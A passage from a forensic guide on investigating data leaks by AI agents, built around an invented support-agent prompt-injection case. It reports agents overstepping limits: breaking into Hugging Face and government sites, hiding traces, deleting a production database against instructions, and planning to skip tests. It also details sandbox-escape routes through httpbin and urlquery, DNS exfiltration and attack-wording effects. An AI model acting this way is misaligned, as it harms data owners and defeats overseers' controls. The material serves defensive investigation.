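3. Send a request from an ordinary computer, to confirm that both receivers record it.
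4. From the copy, try each route separately, using a harmless piece of text in place of real data.
5. Look for the text in the receivers' logs.

The third step guards against a false pass, because the log will be empty whether the block works or the receiver is broken. The fifth step matters because a program can report an error even though its request arrived. Responders learn more by changing the destination or the type of connection, and by sending requests through each permitted service, than by sending the same request 100 times, since a firewall normally applies the same rule each time.

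Responders can't copy an environment that belongs to the AI provider. If a tool ran in one, they can use it to try to contact their own test website, and ask the provider what network limits applied on the day of the incident.

**Settings may have changed since the incident.** On 20 July OpenAI initially denied all outbound access to workloads in its research sandboxes. A test the next day would have shown that outbound access was blocked, but not whether it had been blocked the week before. Most responders create the same problem, because blocking the agent's traffic is one of the first things they do. They have to undo that block in the copy, along with any other changes recorded in the audit log.

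**Responders should ask outside hosts what they recorded.** A host's log can prove that a connection took place even when the sender has no record of it. If a host reports no connection, that is much weaker evidence that none took place, since two of the organisations in Anthropic's review had not noticed a break-in. Responders should therefore ask how far back the host's logs go before drawing any conclusion from the lack of a report.

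### When to close a route

Someone could object that these standards would make every agent's reach count as unlimited. If neither documentation nor a sandbox that its owner had tested is enough to show that a route was closed, then no route can ever be ruled out, and the analysis can't help the people who have to decide whom to notify.

The answer is to close routes one at a time, each for a stated period. Responders can mark a route closed when they have all of the following:

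- a test message that failed to arrive from a faithful copy, at a receiver known to work
- settings in the copy that match those at the time of the incident
- a record that the agent couldn't alter, covering the route for the whole period and showing no traffic

In the OpenAI case, this rule would have let responders exclude a direct connection, which the network controls had refused throughout. They could not have excluded the route through the package server, because three failed attempts satisfy only the first condition. That route would also have failed the third condition, since OpenAI's later reconstruction includes requests from the server to outside addresses.

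Sometimes the third record doesn't exist. If the sandbox had no network connection of any kind, the test and the settings are enough, since there was nothing to carry the traffic. They aren't enough if the agent could use a service with its own internet access. When the test's request to that service fails, it shows that the service refuses ordinary requests, but the service may still have a flaw that an agent could exploit.

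Responders should mark such a route as unknown and estimate how likely the agent was to have used it, based on the kind of agent and what else the logs show. OpenAI's agents had instructions to attack software, ran with reduced safeguards, and left conspicuous traces, including an outage and new administrator accounts. OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This is the company's own test on a single set of tasks, but it fits the common-sense view that an agent answering support tickets is much less likely to break through a firewall. If that agent's logs show no scanning, unexplained accounts or firewall changes, responders can reasonably rank the route among the least likely.

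Investigators should not make the same allowance for a network path that was open all along. Anthropic's models didn't need to find a flaw to get online, and an ordinary agent can use an open path by accident.

### Testing the support agent's sandbox

In the invented case, the company's map shows three routes out of the sandbox whose status is unknown: direct connections, requests through the proxy, and name lookups.

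The responders rebuild the sandbox from their saved copy. The audit log shows one change to the sandbox's network settings since 14:00, the block they added themselves, so they remove that block in the copy. They set up a test website and a name server for a test domain, and confirm from a laptop that both record what they receive. They also find that the company's network-flow log covered the sandbox for all forty minutes.

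| Route out of the sandbox | Test from the copy | Record for 14:00 to 14:40 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Nothing reached the test website | The flow log shows no outside connections | Closed |
| Through the proxy | The firewall stopped the request before it reached the proxy | The flow log shows no connections to the proxy | Closed |
| Name lookup | The lookup reached the test name server | None | Open |

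The first two results also rule out package downloads and telemetry as ways for data to get out. They show that code in the sandbox could not have sent the unmatched 14:21 request, so either the fetch tool repeated its request from a minute earlier or the tool-call log is missing an entry.

The third result adds a route by which data could have left the sandbox. The sandbox could not open a web page, but it could send name lookups to the cloud provider's name server, which forwarded them to the internet. BeyondTrust found the same kind of gap in the AWS tool. The agent could therefore make name lookups throughout the session, including the 28 minutes after it read the customer records.

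The flow log can't show whether the agent used DNS lookups, because it leaves out traffic to the provider's own name server. The responders ask the provider for its query records, but the provider keeps them only for customers who have turned on logging, and the company hadn't. Any remaining record would be on the name server that received the lookups, and if the agent was following the instructions in the ticket, that server may belong to the attacker.

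## Whether data left, which data and how much

The company's map shows that the customer records could have left the support agent's context through web fetches, emails, requests to the model provider, or name lookups from the sandbox. An open route shows only that data could have left. To find out whether any did, responders check the time, size and content of the traffic, and whatever evidence the recipient can provide.

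### Four grades of finding

Responders can rarely give a plain yes or no on whether data left by a particular route, so they need to grade their findings. They should agree on the conditions for each grade before they look at the evidence.

| Grade | When responders can use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A reliable record shows this data reaching the recipient, or sitting where the recipient could open it |
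| Probable | No record shows the data itself, but several records fit a transfer of it, and responders have tested the ordinary explanations and found that they fit worse |
| Not ruled out | The data could have left this way, and the records don't settle whether it did |
| Ruled out | The route was closed, the data could not have fitted or arrived in time, or reliable records cover the whole period and show no transfer |

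A grade applies to one set of data, one recipient and one period. The same request can have two grades if it was too small to contain a whole customer list but large enough to contain the list's email addresses.

"Not ruled out" covers everything from a transfer that almost certainly never happened to one that is about as likely as not, so responders should always explain why they couldn't rule it out. They should also avoid writing only that they "found no evidence" of a transfer, because that is true whether a complete log shows no transfer or no log existed.

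### Time order

A request can't carry data that the agent hadn't yet read. In the invented case, the 14:10 request came two minutes before the query. The responders compare the proxy and database clocks and find them only four seconds apart. They also confirm that the agent kept no memory from earlier sessions and had run no earlier query in this one. They can then rule out that the 14:10 request carried customer records.

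That grade doesn't cover the tickets, which the agent had already begun to read, so the responders have to grade ticket text separately.

The responders also need to know when the period ended. The agent stopped at 14:40, but a program it had started in the sandbox could have kept sending data. The saved copy contains no background program or scheduled job, so the period for the customer records runs from 14:12 to 14:40. If the responders had found one, the period would have lasted until they suspended the sandbox.

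### How much could have fitted

The size of the traffic limits how many people's data it could contain. If the agent sent B bytes after reading the data, and one person's data takes up at least s bytes, the traffic held data on at most B ÷ s people.

The two later requests to the new address add up to 16 kB, or 16,000 bytes:

| Data about each customer | Bytes each | Most customers in 16 kB |
|---|---|---|
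| Full record | 400 | 40 |
| Full record, compressed | 80 | 200 |
| Email address, compressed | 13 | All 1,200 |

The 1,200 email addresses come to 15,600 bytes, or 13 bytes each after compression. A 25-character address can compress that far because so many addresses share the same ending. A volume limit is valid only for the fields it was calculated for, so a report that "at most 40 customers" were affected would be wrong by a factor of 30 if the agent had sent only email addresses.

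A yes-or-no answer about each of the 1,200 customers, such as whether they have missed a payment, takes only 150 bytes, though the recipient would need a list of the customers in the same order to use it. A password fits in almost any request, so volume limits are of little use when the data is a credential.

To get a safe upper limit, responders should make assumptions that favour a larger leak. They should count every byte as data, although part of each request is routine connection information. They should measure compression on all the real records together, because a batch usually compresses better than a single record. They should also ignore the space lost to encoding. Base64, a common way of turning data into plain characters, makes the data a third longer and would cut the 40 full records to 30, but the agent may have used a more efficient encoding.

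The responders suspect that the unmatched 14:21 request was an automatic repeat of the 14:20 request. If it was, the agent sent only 8 kB of distinct data, enough for 20 full records, 100 compressed ones or 615 email addresses. They haven't confirmed this, so they keep the higher figures.

All 1,200 full records could not have fit into 16 kB. Each would have had to shrink from 400 bytes to about 13, and records with different names, addresses and order histories don't compress that far.

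The volume of traffic on a route limits how much data could have left that way, but nobody measured the volume of the name lookups. A name in a lookup can have at most 253 characters, which leaves room for roughly 140 bytes of encoded data. Sending all 480 kB would take about 3,400 lookups, or two per second for 28 minutes. An ordinary program can do that easily, so the company can't put a useful upper bound on how much data left through lookups.

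### Searching for the data itself

If a record includes the content of a request, responders can search the record for the data. They should choose values that appear nowhere else, such as customer numbers, because a common surname will match harmless traffic. Before relying on an empty result, they should check that the search works by searching for text they know is in the record.

An agent may encode data before sending it, as Deep Research did in Radware's attack. Base64 converts three characters at a time, so the same value can be encoded differently depending on where it falls within a group of three. The text "482" becomes "NDgy" on its own, but "x482" becomes "eDQ4Mg==", which a search for "NDgy" would miss. Decoding anything that looks like Base64 and searching the result is safer. Compressed copies have to be unpacked first, and encrypted ones have to be decrypted with the key,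 which may be in the saved copy of the sandbox.

A search can also miss data that has been split up or changed by a calculation. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the forensics company Asymmetric Security, outlines a program that agents linked to OpenAI used on a spreadsheet of Australian prescription statistics. The program averaged twelve values for each row it selected, then sent the results out in pieces inside the addresses of image requests. A search for the spreadsheet's values would miss the averages, and a search of one request at a time could miss a result split across two requests. Responders who recover such a program can run it on the original data and search for its output.

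In the invented case, the responders begin with the familiar sites. After 14:12, the agent's other web fetches went to the company's help site and two suppliers' documentation sites. All three sites log the full addresses they receive, and the fetch tool sends only the address. Every logged address matches an existing page, with nothing added. This comparison is stronger evidence than a failed search for customer numbers, because it would also have revealed data in an encoding nobody thought to try.

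It is harder to determine what the agent sent to the new address, because neither the proxy nor the tool-call log kept the text of the requests, and the company's software had removed earlier web addresses from the saved context to save space. The only remaining record of the content is on the server that received it.

### Language models as log readers

A busy company's logs can run to millions of lines, so responders may want a language model to read them. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on operating-system logs, which record what each program opened, ran and connected to. In the exfiltration task, a model had to name the stolen file and the time it left.

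The test included seven exfiltrations. Five came from attacks that the researchers simulated on their own machines and two from OpTC, a public dataset of recorded attacks. The researchers also gave the models logs of harmless activity, to see what they would wrongly report. These are the combined results for logs in a condensed format:

| Model | Exfiltrations found, out of 7 | False reports | Share of reports that were correct |
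|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 37 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 18 | 28% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 5 | 38% |

The models did better on exfiltration than on any other task, and three of the five found every case. GPT-5 made three false reports, which a responder could check quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 37 in about 76,000 lines, and the same rate over several million lines would produce thousands.

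Seven cases are too few to rank the models, and their ranking changed with the format. In the four cases covered by unprocessed Linux logs, GPT-5 missed one and the smaller GPT-5 mini found all four. Anand and colleagues caution against using their test for head-to-head comparisons. All five models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

An agent incident is also harder to analyze than the test logs. Each exfiltration log covered between 20 seconds and 36 minutes, and the test assumed that an analyst already knew roughly where to look. None of the attacks was designed to deceive a language model. The models also tended to raise false alarms over unusual names and high volumes of activity, both of which are common in an agent's ordinary work.

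A model is therefore useful for finding entries that a person should check against the original log. Its failure to find anything does not justify a conclusion of "ruled out", since two of the five models missed at least two of the seven cases. Responders should also treat the logs as untrusted input, because the support agent's activity log contains the ticket's hidden instructions and a model that reads the log might follow them. The model should have no tools for sending data, and its provider must be authorised to receive the logs' contents.

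Testing AI systems on a whole investigation would be more realistic than testing them on a single log. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conceptual design for such a test, based on the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. Analysing data exfiltration is one of its five tasks. The AI systems would get only the incomplete logs and late alerts that human responders have, with no hints about how the tasks connect.

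### The recipient's copy

The best evidence of what data left is often the copy at its destination. After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, a threat intelligence team examined two public Hugging Face repositories where OpenAI's agents had stored tools and stolen data. According to its report on SC Media, the team listed 544 objects and retrieved 510, including the agents' programs, the output of their commands, and stolen files with most of their contents intact.

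Exposure is confirmed for the stolen files among those 510 objects, because the repositories were open to anyone throughout the campaign. One file held 55 sets of configuration settings from Hugging Face's production systems, and five others were complete records of an earlier security test. Acquisition is also confirmed, because the team downloaded the files and Hugging Face had not chosen to share them with it. The team reported the credentials it found to the affected party and did not publish them.

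The upload times help show how long a stolen credential was usable after it was posted. Amazon issued one credential, for a cloud account, at 18:01 on 11 July. The agents posted it two to three hours later, and it expired at 00:13. Anyone who found it could have used it for three to four hours, so responders would search the account's audit log for that period first. A database credential in the same repositories had no expiry date and would work until someone replaced it.

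Removing the repositories would not remove every copy, because Hugging Face had sent all the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and researchers with a subscription could still get them there. Responders who find their data on a public site should ask which services scan, index or archive that site.

The catalogue can't show everything the agents took. The uploads span eight hours and 36 minutes, or 8%, of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and the agents sent only some of that day's material to these repositories. The team also could not retrieve 34 of the objects it had listed. A file's absence from the catalogue therefore doesn't justify grading its theft as ruled out.

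Many of the objects were tools rather than stolen data, including one for trying to get into a database. A recovered tool shows what the agents tried or prepared to do, but responders need its output or the target's logs to learn whether it worked.

### Records on other people's services

Majid and colleagues had to rely on records that outside services happened to make public. They spent 48 hours on reports that OpenAI's agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026. The agents seem to have had research tasks, such as finding health statistics, in a sandbox that limited their web access. They got around the limits with two free services, in five steps:

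1. The agent wrote a small program to request data from a website.
2. It put the program into a link to httpbin, a service for developers that can turn the content of a link into a web page.
3. It submitted the link to urlquery, a service that opens links in a browser and reports what happens.
4. Urlquery's browser loaded the page and ran the program, which copied the data into something the report would include, such as the page's title.
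5. The agent read the data in urlquery's report.

The website would have received a visit from urlquery, but urlquery makes scan reports public, so the investigators could read the programs and some of the results. They found successful access to staging systems, which organisations use to test changes before publishing them. One belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics agency. As far as the investigators know, all the data returned by the staging systems was public.

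The investigators also found attempts with no sign of success. The agents requested files from a climate research site that might have revealed the site's source code. They also sent the US Department of Education's civil rights database a query that could have made it return extra rows. The investigators did not verify that either attempt produced anything.

The press reported a total of 55 websites, which doesn't reflect these differences and can't be read as a count of exposures. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the agents accessed data, most of it public, from 55 websites. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) that they probed 55 websites, which could include failed attempts.

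Public records don't cover all of the activity. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites* reports that the agents set up temporary email inboxes and private urlquery accounts to download data. Outsiders can't read the private accounts, and the temporary inboxes may no longer exist by the time someone asks for them. Majid and colleagues conclude that public information alone can't rule out access to sensitive data.

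Their conclusion is sound but limited to the evidence they had. The study was quick, and Smalley notes that no outside experts had confirmed it. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that much of the activity was routine research on public information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the organisations named in the study, said that nobody had accessed private information. OpenAI, urlquery and the target websites may each hold records of what the agents requested, and any of these might settle questions that the investigators had to leave open.

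OpenAI had published findings of its own on four Australian bodies a few days earlier. In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for unauthorised access by its models in June. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives the details:

| Organisation | What OpenAI says its models retrieved | What it says they did not access |
|---|---|---|
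| Services Australia | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Individual patient or client records |
| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics | Medical records or identifiable survey responses |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Configuration, operational logs and website metadata | Crime records of individuals |
| AIHW | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public | Individual medical records |

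On this account, OpenAI has confirmed an exposure at Services Australia, because its model took internal files and credentials that the agency had not made public. In the Victorian case, a transfer has been confirmed, but OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, so it is still uncertain whether the transfer was authorised.

OpenAI reports that attempts to bypass the AIHW's access controls failed and that nobody compromised the system. This is compatible with the study by Majid and colleagues, who found that agents reached the AIHW's staging system but found no private data returned. OpenAI's statement is stronger than theirs if it is based on complete records of the agents' requests, but the summary doesn't establish whether it is.

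OpenAI's wording on the Medicare service, run by Services Australia, also varies. OpenAI says in one place that its model did not access individual records, and in another that its review "to date has found no evidence" that anyone's medical records were accessed. The first statement corresponds to "ruled out", but the second could also mean "not ruled out". An agency deciding whether to warn patients should ask OpenAI which it means.

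### Missing logs and Bayes' rule

The company had not turned on DNS logging, so the missing log is not evidence for or against the agent having sent data through name lookups.

A missing log is evidence that an agent used a route if the agent could have switched the log off. Suppose responders think there is a 5% chance that the agent used the route, that it would disable the log half the time if it did, and that the log fails for other reasons in 1% of cases. Finding the log missing raises the chance that the agent used the route to about 72%. Responders should therefore find out why a log is missing before they decide what its absence means.

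To send customer records through the lookups, the agent would probably have written a program in the sandbox. The program might appear in the sandbox's files, its command history, or the code the agent submitted to the tool. The responders check all three and find nothing suspicious.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of this on the probability. It combines the prior, which is the probability before the check, with how likely the clean result would be in each case:

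P(used | clean) = P(used) × P(clean | used) ÷ [P(used) × P(clean | used) + P(not used) × P(clean | not used)]

The responders start with a prior of 5%. They estimate a 30% chance that the records would look clean even if the agent had used the route, because it could have deleted the program. If it hadn't used the route, they assume that the records would certainly look clean:

0.05 × 0.3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.015 ÷ 0.965 ≈ 1.6%

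Out of 1,000 such incidents, the agent would use the route in 50. The records would look clean in 15 of those 50 and in all 950 incidents where it didn't use the route. So 15 of the 965 clean-looking incidents would involve a transfer.

A colleague starts with a prior of 20% because the agent had read hidden instructions. The same evidence lowers this to about 7% (0.06 ÷ 0.86). Both priors are judgements, since nobody has counted how often support agents send records through name lookups. The two results differ more than fourfold only because the priors differ.

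Both results are about a third of their priors, so the check was worth making whichever prior is right. Responders can still use the calculation to compare routes when deciding which to investigate next, and to work out in advance how much another record would help. For example, if a second, independent check also had a 30% chance of missing a transfer, a clean result would lower the 7% probability to about 2%.

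The calculation can't justify changing "not ruled out" to "ruled out", which requires a closed route, a physical limit or a reliable record. It also can't show how many customers were affected. Reporting about 19 victims (1.6% of 1,200 customers) would be wrong, because the agent may have sent data on all 1,200 if it used the route and sent none if it didn't.

Responders who give a probability should also give the range of priors behind it. They should check that the second record is independent of the first. The sandbox's files and its command history are not independent, because an agent that deleted one could have deleted the other. Multiplying 30% by 30% for those two would overstate the evidence.

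### The support agent's grades

Two routes remain to check. The mail server's log lists no message from the agent that afternoon. The company's contract with the model provider covers customer records, and so does its internal approval, so the requests to the model were authorised transfers. The responders can now grade the rest:

| Data and route | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records in the 14:10 request | Ruled out | The agent had not yet read them |
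| Customer records to familiar sites | Ruled out | The sites' logs contain only the addresses of existing pages |
| Customer records by email | Ruled out | The mail server logged no message from the agent |
| All 1,200 full records to the new address, by web fetch | Ruled out | The two requests could hold 200 at most |
| Up to 200 full records, or all 1,200 email addresses, to the new address, by web fetch | Not ruled out | They would fit, and no available record shows the content |
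| Any of the customer records, by name lookup | Not ruled out | The route was open and unlogged |

Some responders would call the transfer probable because the requests at 14:20 and 14:21 came after the query, went to an unfamiliar address and were much larger than the agent's requests to familiar sites, which were all under 1 kB. But the agent had already sent 2 kB to that address before it had any customer records, so it had something else to send. It might have been using an outside translation service for long tickets. The responders haven't yet tested that explanation. The ticket's hidden instructions, which they examine along with the cause, could change the grade.

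They have also asked the company that hosts the new address for its records. The company has preserved the server's logs but won't release them without a court order. If the logs include the full URLs the agent requested, they could show what the agent sent by web fetch, but not what it may have sent by name lookup.

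## Manipulation, mistake or overreach

In the invented case, the company doesn't yet know whether the hidden instructions in the ticket caused its support agent to contact the new address. The cause often affects how serious an exposure is. An attacker who steered the agent probably chose the recipient and wants the data, whereas an agent that made a mistake may have sent the data to a supplier who will delete it when asked.

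### Causes and outcomes

An agent's own user can steer it without any hidden text. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) describes an insider who used their company's AI assistant to stage an attack. Forensic analysis showed the insider had used the assistant to research internal systems, write a program to knock a service offline, and fix errors. The account mentions no stolen data, and it doesn't establish whether the insider lied to the assistant or simply asked. Responders would need the insider's prompts to find out.

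*Agentic AI in the enterprise and the autonomous actor*, a later blog post, retells this case as a data theft. It dates the case to April 2026 and describes an insider using crafted prompts to get records that their own account couldn't open. But the report came out in February, according to *AI, Automation and Attacks*, an article from Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team that investigated the case. Responders who want to use a published case as a precedent should check the investigators' own account.

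Agents also do damage when nobody has manipulated them. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published for the data security vendor Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) counted 188 cases without an attacker among 344 incidents relevant to businesses (55%). They started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, used an AI model to clean and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand.

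The 55% figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a responder's own incident had no attacker. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their sources favour incidents dramatic enough for someone to report, so quiet thefts and unnoticed mistakes are probably missing. Only 22 of the incidents were exposures of data or secrets. The three categories also add up to 218 rather than 188, perhaps because some incidents belong to more than one. In one example, a badly configured database, rather than anything an agent did, seems to have exposed 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot.

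Each cause can occur with or without an exposure:

| Cause | Data exposed | No known exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | In the EchoLeak demonstration, an email led Copilot to put private data in an image's address | Hidden text leads an agent to send a password to a stranger's site, but the proxy refuses the request (invented) |
| Deceptive user | A caller pretends to be a customer, and a support agent gives out that customer's home address (invented) | Palo Alto Networks describes an insider who used an assistant to prepare an attack, possibly under a false pretext |
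| Mistake | A Meta engineer followed an agent's inaccurate advice and opened data to the wrong colleagues | Halamish and Tokarev describe a coding agent that had to close one trading position and moved nearly all of the user's available funds between accounts |
| Overreach | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and put private data in public repositories | Halamish and Tokarev describe an agent at the software company PocketOS that overrode safety instructions and deleted a production database |

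Responders have to check what was in the agent's context to tell a mistake from overreach. Halamish and Tokarev write that agents pursue a goal past a line they were "never told about". Crossing such a line would be a mistake, but the PocketOS agent overreached because it acted against explicit safety instructions.

Responders can therefore search the context for the limit the agent crossed. If the agent had read a prohibition, or had met a block and worked around it, the cause is overreach. If nothing in the context indicated a limit, a mistake is more likely. Responders should check the context as it stood when the agent acted, because the software may have dropped the prohibition when it summarised older messages. "Knowingly" refers to this sequence of events, so responders don't need a theory of what the agent was thinking.

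### Four tests

In the invented case, the responders can read the whole ticket because it is still in the ticket system. In the visible part, the sender asks when an order will arrive. The hidden part describes a "verification step" in which staff submit the ticket to a page at the new address, then look up every customer in the sender's region and submit those records too.

Responders search everything the agent read, in the order it was read, to find where the recipient's address first appears. An address that first appears in outside text points to prompt injection, and one that first appears in the user's request was the user's choice, whether honest or not. If it appears in neither, the agent found it or made it up, so a mistake or overreach is more likely. The search has to cover addresses that were split up or encoded. Outside text can contain an address for innocent reasons, since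 customers often link to their own websites. In this case, the new address first appears in the hidden text, which the agent read at 14:05.

**Whether behaviour changed after the agent read the text.** The support agent had worked for only five minutes before it opened the ticket, so the responders compare its later behaviour with the previous month's sessions. In those, the agent looked up one customer at a time and never submitted anything to an outside site. The change is consistent with an injection, but its timing alone can't show whether the hidden text or the ticket's ordinary question caused it.

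**Whether the task required the action.** The agent needed one customer's record to answer a question about one order, but it retrieved 1,200. The ticket is short and in English, so the agent also had no need for a translation service, which was the ordinary explanation responders had considered. A routine transfer is therefore unlikely, but a mistake is still plausible, because an agent that forgot to filter its query by customer could have retrieved the same 1,200 records.

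Before the query, the agent's reasoning mentions a "verification step", a phrase that appears in its context only in the hidden text. This is good evidence that the hidden text influenced the agent. The phrase's absence would have been much weaker evidence that the text had no influence.

An agent's reasoning text can reveal what it planned to do. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. But they also cite a finding that training can make this evidence unreliable, because models penalised for such reasoning can learn to hide the behaviour. An agent that treats a false instruction as part of its job may also produce reasoning that looks ordinary.

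The results of all four tests are consistent with prompt injection, but they don't establish what the agent would have done without the hidden text. The responders try to find out by running the agent again with that text removed.

### Replay

In a replay, responders put the agent back in the situation it was in before the incident and let it continue. They do this many times, because a model can respond differently to the same context. The company proceeds as follows:

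1. It rebuilds the context from just after the agent read the ticket, using the ticket system and the activity log, and loads the same model version with the same settings.
2. It replaces the tools with imitations that record each request but send nothing. The imitation database returns invented customers, so a replay can't expose real ones.
3. It runs the agent 20 times from that point.
4. It removes the hidden text, changes nothing else, and runs the agent another 20 times.

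| Ticket | Runs that sent customer data to the new address |
|---|---|
| Intact | 14 of 20 |
| Hidden text removed | 0 of 20 |

If the hidden text made no difference, the 14 runs that sent data should be spread across both groups, and the chance of all 14 falling in the first group would be about 1 in 600,000.

Zero out of 20 doesn't prove that the agent would never have sent the data without the hidden text. If it did so at a true rate p, the chance of 20 clean runs in a row would be (1 − p)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 14%:

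(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. The company would need 59 clean runs to lower this limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

Twenty runs are enough for this case. Suppose the agent sends data in 14% of runs without the hidden text and 70% of runs with it. If the text never prevented a transfer, it accounts for 56 of the 70 percentage points, or four-fifths of the transfers in runs with the text.

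The replays also provide evidence about the exposure. In the 14 runs, the agent submitted the ticket, then ran the broad query, then made a larger request, the same order as in the logs. This match, the hidden text and the exclusion of the translation service together raise the transfer of customer records by web fetch from "not ruled out" to "probable". The runs didn't all send the same fields, so they don't show whether the agent originally sent up to 200 full records or only email addresses.

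The agent did not try to send data through a name lookup in any of the 20 runs with the ticket intact. By the same calculation, it could still do so in up to 14% of runs, so that route remains "not ruled out".

### Why the exact wording matters

The hidden text in the ticket looks like a routine office procedure, which may be why it worked. It doesn't mention secrets or tell the agent to ignore its instructions.

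In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much difference such wording makes. They gave each agent an invented secret, told it that it could send the secret to only one trusted server, and asked it to summarise a web page. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret after reading a clean version of the page and leaked it after reading the poisoned one, which is the same comparison used in replay.

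| How the page presented the leak | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ten plainly worded attacks, combined | 0% | 10% |
| The secret as a checksum that the request had to include | 100% | 100% |
| The secret as a configuration value | 100% | 0% |
| The attacker's server under a name resembling the trusted one | 70% | 100% |

In one run with the look-alike server, GPT-4o described posting the page's content "to the trusted collector" in its message. A responder who read only that message would have seen nothing wrong.

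Smaller changes in wording also affected how often an attack worked. Five rewordings of the checksum attack had success rates ranging from 0% to 100% against GPT-4o, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have had about a 96% chance that at least one worked. But inventing a new attack was hard, and 13 pages built around new pretexts failed in all 130 attempts.

Responders therefore have to replay the exact text, because a paraphrase could turn a 100% result into 0%. For the same reason, they can't clear a ticket of suspicion just because the model resisted other attacks in a published test. Searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" isn't enough. A dedicated detector may find more, since the one Rahman and Kim tried flagged every reworded attack and raised no false alarms.

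The percentages are weak evidence about an agent in use today, because all six models in the study are old by late 2026 and each test agent took only one action. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while an OpenAI model accessed directly had leak rates of up to 100%. Rahman and Kim could not determine what protected ChatGPT.

### What can make a replay misleading

Results can vary between batches of runs. When Rahman and Kim repeated their GPT-4o setup, it leaked in 51 of 160 runs, compared with 64 of 160 in their main experiment. So responders should alternate runs with and without the suspicious text, rather than compare today's runs with last week's.

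Removing the text also shortens the ticket and may change its layout. A third set of runs, with harmless text of the same length replacing the removed text, would test whether either change affects the result.

The model may no longer be available, or its provider may have changed it without changing its name. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact model version, the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) and the random seed (a starting number that can help reproduce the same random choices). For severe incidents, they suggest that developers let investigators work with the model on site or through a special connection. If the company can only replay the incident on a newer model, a replay in which the problem doesn't recur is weak evidence about the old one.

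A replayed agent may also do something the original didn't, such as opening a page with no recorded result. Responders then have to supply a plausible page, and every later step depends partly on their guess. They should report how many runs needed such guesses.

Even a perfect replay shows only what the agent tends to do, not what the original requests contained.

### Tracing an output to its source

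The company knew which text to remove. In a session with hundreds of documents, responders first have to find that text, and removing one document at a time can miss the cause.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for the release date of a television season. One document contains an injected instruction to answer "April 22, 2025", and an ordinary article gives the same date. If a responder removes only one document, the model can still get the date from the other, so neither appears to matter. In the same way, if a second ticket had contained the same hidden text, the support agent might have kept sending data after responders cleaned the first. Responders should search for other copies and remove them all at once.

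Testing each document on its own has the opposite weakness, because two texts may work only in combination. One of their attacks produces the wrong answer only when the model reads both a text that gives Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea" and a text that instructs it to answer with Bob's favourite phrase.

TracLLM is designed to handle both cases. It divides the context into groups of passages and measures how much each group raises the probability of the output, including when other groups are present. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them, and repeats the process until each remaining group is a single passage.

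Wang and colleagues tested it on documents that averaged between about 10,600 and 18,400 words, inserting a malicious instruction five times in each. Every method had to name five passages. Precision is the share of named passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method named.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.84 | 6–11 minutes |
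| Test each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.83 | 4–5 seconds |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 0.13–0.18 | 3–8 minutes |
| Ask the model to cite its source | 0.21–0.25 | 0.16–0.22 | 2–3 seconds |

Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM in a fraction of the time, because each copy of the instruction could work by itself. But when two texts had to work together, TracLLM found 95% of the malicious passages, compared with 14% for the faster method. Responders could reasonably start with the faster method and turn to TracLLM if no single passage reproduces what the agent did.

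Asking the model which text it had relied on worked badly. A stronger model than the small one tested might do better, but an attacker can inject instructions that make a model cite the wrong text.

TracLLM normally needs the probability the model assigns to an output, which some providers don't make available. For one such model, Wang and colleagues compared the wording of outputs instead.

A passage that influenced the agent isn't necessarily malicious. Wang and colleagues recall that Google's AI search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, based on a joke from Reddit. Tracing the answer would lead to the joke, but its writer hadn't tried to steer an AI model, so this was a mistake rather than manipulation.

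*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the injected text without using the agent's model. It splits a document where the meaning shifts, then uses a detector to find the segments that contain instructions. It also checks which segments don't fit the text around them, to find data that the attacker added after those instructions.

On one benchmark, PromptLocate had precision and recall of at least 0.95 against every attack in the main test. The results on AgentDojo's simulated tasks are more relevant to agents:

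| AgentDojo tasks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Travel | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Office | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Slack | 0.97 | 0.73 |

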